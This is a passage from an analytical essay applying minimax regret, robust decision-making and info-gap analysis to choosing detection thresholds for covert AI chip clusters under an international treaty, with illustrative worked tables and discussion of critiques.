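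Anderson and Zachary show that a minimax regret decision can depend on very few scenarios. If the parties could choose any detection threshold between 1,000 and 100,000 chips, and regret rose steadily on either side of each takeoff model's best threshold, at most two models would determine the choice. If experts supplied 50 models, at least 48 would make no difference. More scenarios can matter when there is a short list of separate options. In one of their examples, a choice between three projects to build, removing any of the five scenarios changes the decision.

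British electricity planning has run into this problem. Each year National Grid recommends how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter, using minimax regret, which it calls "least worst regret". Too little capacity risks blackouts and too much wastes money, much as a detection requirement can be too loose or too strict. In its 2015 analysis for the winter of 2019–20, National Grid valued unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. An extra megawatt was therefore worth buying if it prevented just under three megawatt-hours of unmet demand.

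The analysis covered five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a severe winter. Minimax regret gave a recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary recalculated the result and found that it depended on only two of the variations, the most extreme at either end. The other 17 scenarios, including all five main ones, had no effect. After they presented this to National Grid, its 2017 report examined the choice of scenarios at length, and that year's recommendation held up. In 2021, a government-appointed panel was still worried about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were.

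Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax regret largely replaces arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of extreme scenarios. This criticism is serious for AI, because more extreme takeoff models are easy to invent and hard to refute. They propose letting planners state rough comparisons of probability, for example that an extreme scenario is no more likely than the main scenario it modifies. The rule then minimises the largest average regret across all sets of probabilities consistent with those comparisons.

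Suppose the delegations in the worked example agree only that the faster model is no likelier than the software-driven one. The middle requirement's average regret is then at most 26.5, which occurs when each of these models has a probability of one half. The maximum is 34.5 for the loose requirement and 35 for the strict one, so the middle requirement again has the lowest. The delegations might agree on how the models' likelihoods compare even if they could never agree on exact probabilities.

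### A hundred climate models

The closest precedent for choosing under rival takeoff models comes from climate policy. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining five projections of population and growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five of the damage from warming. They calculated the best path for emissions cuts in each model, then tried all 100 paths in all 100 models and computed the regret of each pair.

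Within each model, they averaged over quantities whose probabilities they were willing to estimate, such as how strongly temperature responds to emissions, but they did not assign probabilities to the models themselves when calculating the largest regrets. The treaty example has a similar structure. Each cell includes the chances of detection, and each column represents a rival takeoff model.

The path that minimizes the largest regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, earlier than about 80 percent of the candidates. Its expected peak warming ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C depending on the model, compared with 1.8 to 5°C across all the combinations. The path ends emissions this early because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret was about 15 times as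 high. Models in which warming permanently slows economic growth produced most of the extreme cases.

Minimax regret therefore selected a strict option in the climate study and a moderate one in the worked example, where the regrets of the loose and strict requirements are nearly equal, at 32 and 35. The rule is not inherently cautious, because its result depends on which mistake does more harm. Nobody has yet estimated this for AI treaties in nearly as much detail as in the climate study.

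Rennels and colleagues contrast their result with a policy that gives all 100 models equal weight, which ends emissions nearly 30 years later. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in the available options rather than from the use of regret. They also selected the path with the smallest average regret, which reaches zero in 2050 too. But minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare with equal weights, as long as both rules choose from the same options. In this study, the regret rules were limited to the 100 candidates, each ideal for a single model, while the equal-weights policy could follow any feasible path. A treaty analysis should apply every rule to the same list of requirements.

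The study also has five models of climate damage but only two of the cost of cutting emissions, both adapted from the same older model. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they could explore. If cuts could be far more expensive than either cost model allows, the regret from cutting too fast would be larger. Treaty drafters could easily repeat the imbalance by collecting many takeoff models but only one estimate of what inspections cost. If the risk that strict inspections prevent an agreement were 60 percent instead of 30, the strict requirement's regret in the gradual model would rise from 35 to 65.

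## Stress-testing requirements with robust decision-making

Under minimax regret, adding one takeoff model changed the choice. In robust decision-making, analysts test each option in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, and try to repair it.

The method comes from RAND, where Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. It grew out of an argument about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to forecast the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. The eventual reply was that a model can improve a decision by exposing a plan's weak points, even if it predicts nothing. Lempert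 (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

### The steps

An analysis has five steps, and people usually go round them several times.

1. Analysts and the people responsible for the decision agree on the options, the uncertain quantities, the measures of success and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs every option through the model in every future. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertain quantities.
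3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate an option's failures from its successes. They call this scenario discovery.
4. They compare what each option costs with what it protects against, and work out how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be before a different option became the better choice.
5. Everyone uses the results to invent better options, which go back to step 2.

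In classical decision analysis, the parties must agree how likely each future is before they calculate the best option, so delegations that disagree about takeoff may never get past the first stage. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that such planning ends either in gridlock, because nobody can agree on the assumptions, or in overconfident plans that fail when the forecast is wrong.

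In robust decision-making, the delegations start with a proposed requirement and look for the conditions under which it would fail. They need to agree on a model, but they can then agree on these conditions even if one delegation expects gradual progress and another expects a software explosion, because the conditions don't depend on either forecast.

### Scenario discovery

Analysts can find the failures on a chart when only two quantities are uncertain, but with thirty they need an algorithm. A common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999.

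PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, such as the 5 percent of futures with the highest values of one quantity, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. It then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because each slice is thin, so one bad cut does little damage.

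The result is a series of shrinking boxes, and analysts choose one using two measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Further cuts usually raise density and lower coverage. Analysts also want a box with few sides, because a minister can remember a warning with two conditions more easily than one with nine.

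### A test with 1,611 futures

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) illustrate robust decision-making with an early study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert (2000). Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon, comparing a tax, a subsidy, both and neither. In their model, many simulated energy users choose between technologies and learn from one another's experience.

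The model had 30 uncertain inputs. A search algorithm selected 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible while still reproducing the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Their mid-21st-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten.

The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The combination had lower regret than the tax except in futures where warming did little damage or new technology spread easily without help. Even in those futures, the combination's regret was fairly small, whereas the tax alone had fairly large regrets elsewhere. Robalino and Lempert had looked closely at only a few of the 30 inputs, so they used an algorithm to search the others for a future that would overturn their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

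They offered governments general advice rather than a plan for a particular agency. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states, later used the method in a study of the Colorado River. Analysts worked out the best set of projects for each of many futures. They then designed plans that begin with the projects found in most of those sets and add others depending on which future occurs. The states that share the river had competing interests, but the analysis helped them agree on what threatened the supply and how to respond.

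In the climate study, Robalino and Lempert could throw out any future that failed to reproduce 50 years of history. Treaty analysts would have no history of AI takeoff to check against, so they would have to keep many more futures, probably including some that make no sense.

### Nine futures for the treaty

A small version of the test is easy to do by hand. The model is the deadline formula, which gives the time to danger, T, from N (the chips needed at signing) and g (the yearly gain from better algorithms). Combining three values of N (100,000, 1 million and 10 million H100-equivalents) with three values of g (1.5, 3 and 10) gives nine futures.

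Suppose a covert project is exactly at the detection threshold and will become dangerous in T years. If inspectors have a chance q of detecting it each year, they find it in time with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ. A requirement passes in a given future if this probability is at least 90 percent. All the numbers are illustrative, and the costs come from the loss table.

| N | g | Loose | Middle | Strict |
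|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 0% (fails) | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0% (fails) | 85.3% (fails) | 94.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0% (fails) | 60% (fails) | 75% (fails) |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 3 | 92.0% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| 1 million | 10 | 70% (fails) | 84% (fails) | 87.5% (fails) |
| 10 million | 1.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
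| 10 million | 3 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 million | 10 | 91% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Futures passed | | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Cost | | 2 | 10 | 40 |

The loose requirement scores zero in the top three rows because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be dangerous on its first day.

The middle requirement fails in three futures, and what they have in common can be found with the reasoning behind PRIM. The full box holds nine futures, three of them failures, so density is 33 percent. Cutting the futures in which N is 10 million removes three successes, and cutting those in which g is 1.5 removes two more. That leaves four futures, including all three failures, so density rises to 75 percent and coverage stays at 100 percent. Keeping only the futures in which g is 10 would raise density to 100 percent but lose one of the three failures.

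The box of four covers futures in which the dangerous capability needs no more than a million chips and algorithms improve at least threefold a year. The middle requirement may fail in these futures and passes in all others. Because this model is a single formula, analysts can also calculate the exact boundary. The requirement passes whenever a 10,000-chip project would need at least 2.5 years to become dangerous.

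Each stricter requirement passes every future that the next looser one passes, plus one more. Going from loose to middle gives up 8 points and raises the chance of timely detection in the future it adds from zero to 99.5 percent. Going from middle to strict gives up 30 points and raises the chance in the future it adds from 85.3 to 94.5 percent. A count of passes makes these gains look equal, so negotiators should see the percentages too.

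The count is also sensitive to the annual detection chances, which nobody has measured. If the loose requirement's chance were 65 percent instead of 70, it would pass in three futures instead of five. If the strict requirement's chance were 54 percent instead of 50, it would pass in eight. A proper analysis would vary these chances along with N and g.

It would also vary the size of the hidden cluster. The table assumes that a violator builds exactly at the threshold, but if a state hid 100,000 chips, all three requirements would fail in the top three futures because the project would become dangerous before there was time to find it.

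### What to watch, and when to switch

Negotiators who adopt the middle requirement assume that either the dangerous capability needs a great many chips or algorithms improve slowly. RAND's planners call an assumption like this load-bearing, because the plan fails if it is false. They look for actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, preparations in case it doesn't, and signposts, which are trends that would show in time that it is failing.

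Slowing the spread of better algorithms is one way to protect the assumption. If the treaty could hold g to 3 at most, the futures with g = 10 would become g = 3, and the middle requirement would pass in seven of the nine futures, as many as the strict one. The nine-future table doesn't show whether secrecy about algorithms would be less of a burden than the strict requirement's extra 30 points.

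The natural signposts are N and g. Laboratories could report each year how much computing power a fixed set of tasks requires, which would give the parties an estimate of g. N is harder to estimate because nobody can directly measure how much computing power an unbuilt capability would need, but the parties could track how much the most capable lawful systems use.

Robust decision-making often produces plans with triggers like these. In the climate study, the subsidy stopped automatically once a technology reached a set market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years. A treaty could likewise start with the middle requirement and move to strict inspections if estimated g passed an agreed level.

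The parties would have to switch quickly. Suppose that N is 100,000, g is 3, and a covert project of 10,000 chips starts on the day the treaty does. The project becomes dangerous after 2.1 years, and inspectors have a 60 percent chance of finding it each year. Suppose also that placing inspectors in laboratories and interviewing staff would raise this to 72 percent, because these measures alone would expose 30 percent of such projects a year. If the parties switch after one year, the total chance of finding the project in time is 90.1 percent, which just passes, but if they switch after 18 months, it is 88.2 percent and the plan fails.

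Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, also points out that where everyone has reasons to keep information secret, a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. Governments would therefore have to pay for preparations they will mostly never use, such as training inspectors for visits the treaty does not yet allow. Making the switch automatic would also help, because a government with something to hide would find reasons to dispute the evidence.

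### Whether counting futures smuggles in probabilities

Lempert and his colleagues favour options that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Philosophers call this rule robust satisficing, from the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) argues that people who try to maximise expected value under severe uncertainty may be deceiving themselves. It recommends that they decide what outcome would be good enough and then look for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

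The word "widest" troubles Mogensen and Thorstad. The strict requirement passes in seven of the nine futures, but choosing it for that reason looks very much like assuming that the nine are equally likely. When Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a robustness criterion in 1972, they already noted that it is equivalent to the expected-value rule with equal weights if an acceptable result scores 1 and any other result scores 0.

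A bigger sample doesn't remove the problem. Suppose analysts replace the nine futures with a very large number drawn from the same ranges, N from 100,000 to 10 million and g from 1.5 to 10. They could spread the futures evenly by ratio, which puts as many values of N between 100,000 and 1 million as between 1 million and 10 million, or evenly by amount, which puts about nine in ten values of N above 1 million.

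| Requirement | Share of futures passed, spread by ratio | Share passed, spread by amount |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 44% | 68% |
| Middle | 72% | 90% |
| Strict | 84% | 95% |

Somebody who wanted a requirement to pass in at least 80 percent of futures would reject the middle requirement based on the first column and accept it based on the second, even though both columns reflect the same knowledge about AI. An analyst who picks a sampling method is in effect picking probabilities, perhaps without noticing.

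Mogensen and Thorstad consider one possible solution, counting probability distributions instead of futures. Analysts would take every distribution that the evidence allows and count how many give a requirement an acceptable expected result. At first this seems to make the problem worse, because it looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities, which Savage argued reduce to ordinary ones. For example, someone who thinks the chance of a fast takeoff is equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent is in the same position as someone who puts it at 40 percent.

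But a count of distributions is a probability only if exactly one of them is correct. Some philosophers believe that when evidence is poor, no precise probability is correct, and a reasonable person's opinion is as vague as the evidence. On that view, the whole set of distributions describes the person's opinion, and the size of one part of the set isn't a probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this reply will persuade. RAND's analysts often write that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist and people just don't know them. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures, as RAND's analysts more often do, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad think the charge of smuggling is harder to evade in that case.

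For a treaty, the better defence is probably to rely less on counting. The middle requirement fails when a 10,000-chip project needs less than 2.5 years, however analysts draw their sample. The strict requirement passes everywhere the middle one does, so it is more robust whatever the probabilities. The parties need probabilities only when they ask whether the extra protection is worth 30 points, and at that stage it is more honest to state them openly. In a 2006 passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and three colleagues similarly wrote that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to ponder.

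### Why settle for good enough

Simon's practical reason for satisficing was that searching takes effort. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound and buys the first one that qualifies. The next apple might be better, but looking for it would take more time than the improvement is worth.

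This reason doesn't carry over easily to a treaty, where the main options are all available at once. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a person can care about robustness without satisficing. Under the domain criterion, which Starr proposed in the 1960s, people choose the option that is best on the largest number of probability distributions.

Their defence of "good enough" comes from voting theory. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, as in most national elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every acceptable option, and the option with the most approvals wins.

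When voters can name only one favourite, similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. If someone splits the combination into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30 percent, and the tax wins although nobody has changed their mind. Letting voters approve both versions avoids this. The same problem can arise with detection requirements, because anyone can replace a proposed threshold of 10,000 chips with two options, 9,000 and 11,000.

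The defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RAND's analysts usually set it in terms of regret, which depends on the other options on the list. Suppose the parties accept any requirement whose regret is no more than 50 points. In the original regret table, all three requirements meet this standard under every takeoff model. When the proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain is added to the list, only the strict requirement still does.

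Lempert, Popper and Bankes preferred regret because leaders want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad think that protection against spoilers should count for much more. They add that whether an outcome is a catastrophe usually doesn't depend on the alternatives. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if people learned that it was already too late to prevent it, although their regret would then be zero. A rival's decisive advantage would likewise still be a catastrophe if it could not have been prevented.

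The nine-future test uses a fixed standard, a 90 percent chance of timely detection, so adding options can't change which requirements pass. But the results depend on the standard chosen. At 80 percent, the loose, middle and strict requirements pass in five, eight and eight of the futures. At 95 percent, they pass in three, five and five. In both cases, the strict requirement loses the lead it has over the middle one at 90 percent. A delegation that wanted to avoid intrusive inspections could argue about the standard instead of about takeoff. It would be wise to settle the standard before anyone has seen the results.

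Mogensen and Thorstad also admit that their defence is incomplete. Approving every acceptable option may be better than naming one favourite, but many other voting methods exist, and some need no standard of acceptability. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule.

One objection to robust decision-making is that governments should simply minimise expected loss. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* answers this by distinguishing what makes a decision right from the procedure people should follow to reach it. Parents who calculated the expected value of every kindness would probably raise their children worse than parents who acted from affection, even if the right action is always the one with the best expected result. Similarly, the best detection requirement may be the one with the lowest expected loss, but delegations may still get closer to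 it by stress-testing proposals than by arguing over a probability for each takeoff model.

The paper argues that methods like RAND's especially suit institutions. Institutions usually decide in groups whose members hold different opinions, and they can afford elaborate modelling, with stakes high enough to justify the expense. All of this is true of treaty negotiations.

The case for robust decision-making would be more convincing with evidence that it works. Mogensen and Thorstad note that these methods are recent and that their effects on long-term policy will take decades to appear. There is good evidence that traditional forecasting does badly under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't show that robust decision-making does better than other alternatives. Evidence from AI treaties will be hard to get, since governments are unlikely to sign enough of them to compare.

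### First steps in AI governance

In 2023, a series of forum articles called *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* introduced these methods to researchers in AI governance. Its second article, *Rebooting AI Governance*, proposes a simulation in which AI developers, regulators, the public and perhaps AI systems act on their own goals and respond to each other. An algorithm would search for policies for which improving any one measure would worsen another. Analysts would then retest those policies in tens of thousands of futures.

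*Rebooting AI Governance* lists inputs quite closely related to verification. The uncertain quantities include the pace of a rapid gain in capability, the number of secret laboratories and the computing power needed to run human-level AI, and the policies to test include monitoring the chip supply chain. But the article is a research plan, and its author calls the outline of the model very rough and preliminary.

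The plan may also be too ambitious for a first attempt. A simulation of everyone involved in AI governance needs a rule for how each of them behaves, and most of those rules would be guesses. A detection requirement needs only two estimates, the time a covert project takes to become dangerous and the chance of finding it each year. These are hard to make too, but negotiators can check each one.

Mengesha recommends robust decision-making for the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, arguing that these policies focus on preventing accidents and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry where laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. An independent panel would write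 the scenarios, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

Treaty parties could use something similar for covert projects. If each government filed in advance how it would respond to the discovery of a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, the others would know how much of the deadline to reserve for that response. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Uncertainty about N could similarly make governments less willing to accept inspection.

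The most direct proposal, from Drescher in June 2026, is to build a shared, open model that could generate tens of thousands of AI futures and to set up a consultancy that would adapt it to each think tank's needs. Existing software can already run the tests and find clusters of failures. Drescher was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance at the time. If that is right, nobody had applied robust decision-making to AI verification either. The nine-future table above is an illustration and is not based on a real study.

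Drescher lists correlated mistakes among the risks of a shared model. Think tanks that work separately tend to make different errors, whereas those that all adapt one model may overlook the same thing. Two treaty delegations that use the same model will find it easier to agree, but an error in it would mislead them both. Drescher thinks the benefits of sharing a model outweigh the risk and that think tanks could reduce the risk by coordinating openly. Delegations could reduce it fairly cheaply by having separate teams build separate models and then comparing the futures in which the middle requirement fails.

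## Measuring tolerance for error with info-gap analysis

Robust decision-making needs a range for each uncertain quantity, and the share of futures in which a requirement passes depends on how analysts choose values within that range. Info-gap analysis needs only a best estimate. Analysts then calculate how wrong the estimate can be before an option stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to be sure of a decision.

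### From a beam to a treaty

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, starts with a beam supported at both ends. An engineer has estimated the load but doesn't know how far off the estimate might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the beam is 4 metres long, the estimated load is 1,000 newtons per metre, and the beam fails if its bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends it, exceeds 3,000 newton-metres. The moment is greatest at the centre, where it equals the load per metre times the length squared, divided by 8. The estimated load produces a moment of 2,000 newton-metres, which is within the limit. The beam reaches its limit at 1,500 newtons per metre, so its robustness is 500 newtons per metre, the most the load can exceed the estimate without the beam failing.

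An info-gap analysis has three parts. The first is a model that connects the choice and the unknown quantity to a result, like the bending formula. The second is a standard the result must meet. The third is a set of ranges of increasing width h around the best estimate. At h = 0 the range contains only the estimate, and each wider range includes all the narrower ones. The analyst doesn't have to specify how wide the true range is.

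Let R(a, u) be the result of option a when the unknown quantity is u, let U(h) be the range of width h, and let r be the standard. The robustness of the option is

ĥ(a, r) = max { h : min over u in U(h) of R(a, u) ≥ r }.

The inner minimum finds the worst result within a range. The outer maximum widens the range until that worst result just meets the standard. For a result that should be small, such as a loss, the analyst instead finds its largest value in the range and checks that it stays below the standard.

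In the treaty example, N, the number of chips needed at signing, stays at 1 million H100-equivalents. The best estimate of g, the yearly gain from better algorithms, is 3. The standard is again a 90 percent chance of timely detection. Each range contains every g within a fraction h of the estimate, so h = 0.5 covers 1.5 to 4.5. Only the upper end matters, because slower progress gives inspectors more time.

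By the deadline formula, a requirement with annual detection chance q meets the standard as long as

g ≤ (1 − q)^(−k),

where k is 1, 2 and 3 for projects exactly at the loose, middle and strict thresholds. The limit is 1/0.3 = 3.33 for the loose requirement, 1/0.4² = 6.25 for the middle one and 1/0.5³ = 8 for the strict one. Subtracting 3 from each limit and dividing by 3 gives the robustness. For a standard that allows a chance m of missing the project, the exponent becomes −k/log₁₀(1/m). All the results are illustrative.

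| Requirement | Highest g at the 90% standard | Robustness at 80% | Robustness at 90% | Robustness at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.33 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Middle | 6.25 | 3.59 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Strict | 8 | 5.53 | 1.67 | 0.65 |

At the 90 percent standard, the middle requirement would fail only if g were a little over twice the estimate, while the loose one fails with an error of just 11 percent.

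Robustness falls as the standard rises. Ben-Haim notes that this is sometimes called the pessimist's theorem. He also points out that a predicted result has no robustness. For example, if g is exactly 3, the middle requirement gives a 97.9 percent chance of timely detection. A government that promises its parliament 97.9 percent will break the promise if algorithms improve even slightly faster than expected.

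### When the more robust option changes

The strict requirement ranks first at every standard in the table because the calculation leaves out the burden of inspections. In the loss table, that burden is 2 points for the loose requirement, 10 for the middle one and 40 for the strict one. Moving from loose to middle adds 0.97 to the robustness and 8 points to the burden, while moving from middle to strict adds 0.58 to the robustness and 30 points to the burden. Info-gap analysis does not determine whether the gain from middle to strict justifies the added burden.

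Moffitt, Stranlund and Field (2005) included costs when they applied the method to searching shipping containers for a terrorist weapon in *Inspections To Avert Terrorism*. Inspecting more ships always lowers the risk of a successful attack, but they found that it doesn't always make a guaranteed minimum of expected utility more robust, presumably because inspections cost money whether or not there is an attack.

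Treaty drafters can do something similar by setting a limit on total loss, which includes cost and harm. At g = 3, the loss is 18 points under the middle requirement and 42 under the strict one. At g = 10, the losses are 80 and 70, respectively. Suppose each loss rises linearly between these two values of g.

| Largest acceptable loss | Robustness of middle | Robustness of strict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
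| 66 | 1.81 | 2.00 |

The robustness curves for the middle and strict requirements cross at an acceptable loss of about 62. Parties that insist on a lower loss should prefer the middle requirement, and parties that can accept a higher one should prefer the strict requirement. The middle requirement has a lower predicted loss than the strict one, but its loss grows faster as g rises. The loose requirement is less robust than the middle one at every acceptable loss in this range.

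Ben-Haim calls such a switch "preference reversal." In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he connects it to the "innovation dilemma," a choice between a familiar technology and one that looks better but is much less certain. He concludes that the right choice depends on the outcome people need.

Drafters might face this dilemma when considering new monitoring hardware. Suppose that inspectors and a chip register have an estimated 60 percent chance of finding a 10,000-chip project each year. Untested sensors have an estimated 75 percent chance, but experts consider that estimate three times as uncertain. If the parties need at least a 57 percent chance, the familiar methods have 3 points to spare and the sensors have 18. Dividing the sensors' margin by three to account for the extra uncertainty gives 6, so the sensors are more robust. At g = 3, however,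 the parties need only a 42 percent chance for a project of this size. The familiar methods then have 18 points to spare and the sensors have 33, or 11 after the same adjustment, so the familiar methods are more robust.

When an option must meet several standards at once, one approach in Ben-Haim's notes is to score it by its lowest robustness on any of them. If the parties also refused any requirement with more than a 20 percent risk of preventing an agreement, the strict requirement would score zero, because its estimated risk is already 30 percent. The middle requirement's estimated risk of 6 percent could more than triple before exceeding that limit, so its score would remain 1.08. This comparison treats a doubling of g and a doubling of the political risk as equally large errors, a judgment that drafters would have to defend.

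### Opportuneness

An estimate can also be wrong in a helpful direction. Ben-Haim's second measure, opportuneness, is the smallest error that makes a windfall possible. If w is the level that counts as a windfall, then

β̂(a, w) = min { h : max over u in U(h) of R(a, u) ≥ w }.

Low values are better here, because a small piece of luck is then enough.

Suppose the parties would regard a total loss of 8 or less as a windfall. If losses again change in a straight line, the loose requirement's loss falls to 8 when g is about 1.6, which is 46 percent below the estimate, so its opportuneness is 0.46. The middle and strict requirements carry losses of 10 and 40 points even if they prevent all harm. No error in g can bring those losses down to 8, so their opportuneness is infinite. The loose requirement is therefore the most opportune, although it is also the least robust.

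Ben-Haim observes that people who work on health or technological safety mostly care about robustness, and suggests using opportuneness to break ties. Giving up a little robustness can also be worthwhile if it makes a windfall much more likely. In the treaty example, neither argument supports the loose requirement, because the gap in robustness between it and the middle one is too large.

### Six searches that find nothing

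The Technion's *National Security* page lists several dozen publications on topics including bioterrorism, deterrence and police profiling. One of them, *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019), studies how to divide a defence budget when nobody knows the likelihood of war. It concludes that it is usually better to aim for a good enough expected utility, and make that as robust as possible, than to maximise expected utility.

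*Interpreting Null Results from Measurements with Uncertain Correlations* (Ben-Haim, 2011) examines a problem closer to treaty inspection, in which inspectors look repeatedly for something harmful, such as a disease or a weapon, and never find it. If the searches are independent, each empty one strengthens the case that there is nothing to find. But they may not be independent, since bored inspectors may assume that nothing is there because their colleagues found nothing, and a target that has escaped once may be better hidden the next time.

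His numerical example has six empty searches and two estimates of the chance that a single search is empty. The first is 0.9915, since six independent searches would then all be empty 95 percent of the time. The second is 0.9955. If the searches are independent, the first estimate has no error and the second is off by 0.004.

Ben-Haim then lets the chance of six empty results vary from 95 percent. That chance could fall to zero if an empty search guaranteed that another would find something, or rise to 99.15 percent if every search repeated the first one's result. Here h is the fraction of the distance from 95 percent to these extremes. With an allowed error of 0.0044, the first estimate has a robustness of 0.025 and the second 0.050, but the first is more robust when the allowed error is smaller.

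Doubts about independence can therefore favour the more reassuring estimate, which Ben-Haim admits may seem counter-intuitive. The starting estimate is also very optimistic. Six independent searches would all find nothing 5 percent of the time even if each had only a 61 percent chance of finding nothing, so a standard 95 percent lower confidence limit on that chance would be 61 percent. Treaty inspectors could use his method of testing for correlation without using his figures.

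The performance of the three requirements also depends on the assumption that years are independent, because the example multiplies the chances of escape from year to year. Let h measure the dependence between years, from 0, where they are independent, to 1, where a project that escapes in its first year escapes forever. With g fixed at 3, the loose requirement meets the 90 percent standard up to h = 0.09, the middle one up to 0.21 and the strict one up to 0.18. The strict requirement drops to second place for this kind of error because it has the lowest annual detection chance and needs more than six years of repeated searching to make up for it.

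### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap theory since 2007. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that its robustness measure is a simple case of Wald's worst-case rule. He also equates the measure with the radius of stability, which is how far a system can move from a given point before it stops meeting its conditions. According to his working paper *Risk Analysis 101*, the radius of stability was already about 40 years old when it was reinvented in info-gap theory in 2001.

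The worst-case rule also finds the most robust requirement if each combination of a requirement and a range width is a separate option. An option's payoff is the width if the requirement meets the standard everywhere in that range, and zero if it fails anywhere. The option with the best worst-case payoff therefore has the widest range over which any requirement always meets the standard, which makes its requirement the most robust.

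Troffaes and Gosling found a similar connection in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three methods for deciding how many animals to test at a border. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the info-gap solution for a given range is also a minimax solution, meaning it has the smallest worst-case expected loss over that range. Sniedovich writes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 24* (2010) that some papers Ben-Haim co-authored describe the method as worst-case analysis.

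His more damaging objection is that the test starts from an estimate that may be very poor. Sniedovich (2012) calls it incautious to use such a measure under severe uncertainty. In a version for ecologists, *Fooled by local robustness*, he calls such models "utterly unsuitable" when the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which parts are likely. A requirement that does well near the estimate may do badly elsewhere, and the analyst has little reason to think the true value is near the estimate.

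In the worked example, all three requirements fail the 90 percent standard if g is really 10, as they did in the nine-future table with the same N. The strict requirement's robustness of 1.67 covers values of g only up to 8. If the drafters had started from 10, the best guess in Epoch AI's article, every requirement would have had zero robustness at that standard, and the method could not have ranked them.

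A bad estimate of N can reverse the ranking. If N is 100 million instead of 1 million, the highest tolerable g becomes 37 for the loose requirement, 39 for the middle one and 32 for the strict one. The strict requirement now comes last, partly because it still requires detecting a project of 1,000 chips, which the other two don't. Drafters who had estimated N at 1 million could not have seen this from the robustness figures.

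### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim calls Sniedovich's discussion tendentious and says it misses the point. He argues that a worst-case analyst asks how bad things could get, which requires a meaningful worst case, while an info-gap analyst asks how wrong the models can be with the result still acceptable, which makes sense even if nobody can put an upper limit on the error. He accepts that the two methods sometimes recommend the same thing.

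This reply is convincing about practice, though it does not refute the mathematics. Drafters who apply the worst-case rule to takeoff must name the highest credible value of g, and a dispute over whether that is 10 or 50 could stall them. But they can calculate, without settling the dispute, that the strict requirement tolerates a g of up to 8.

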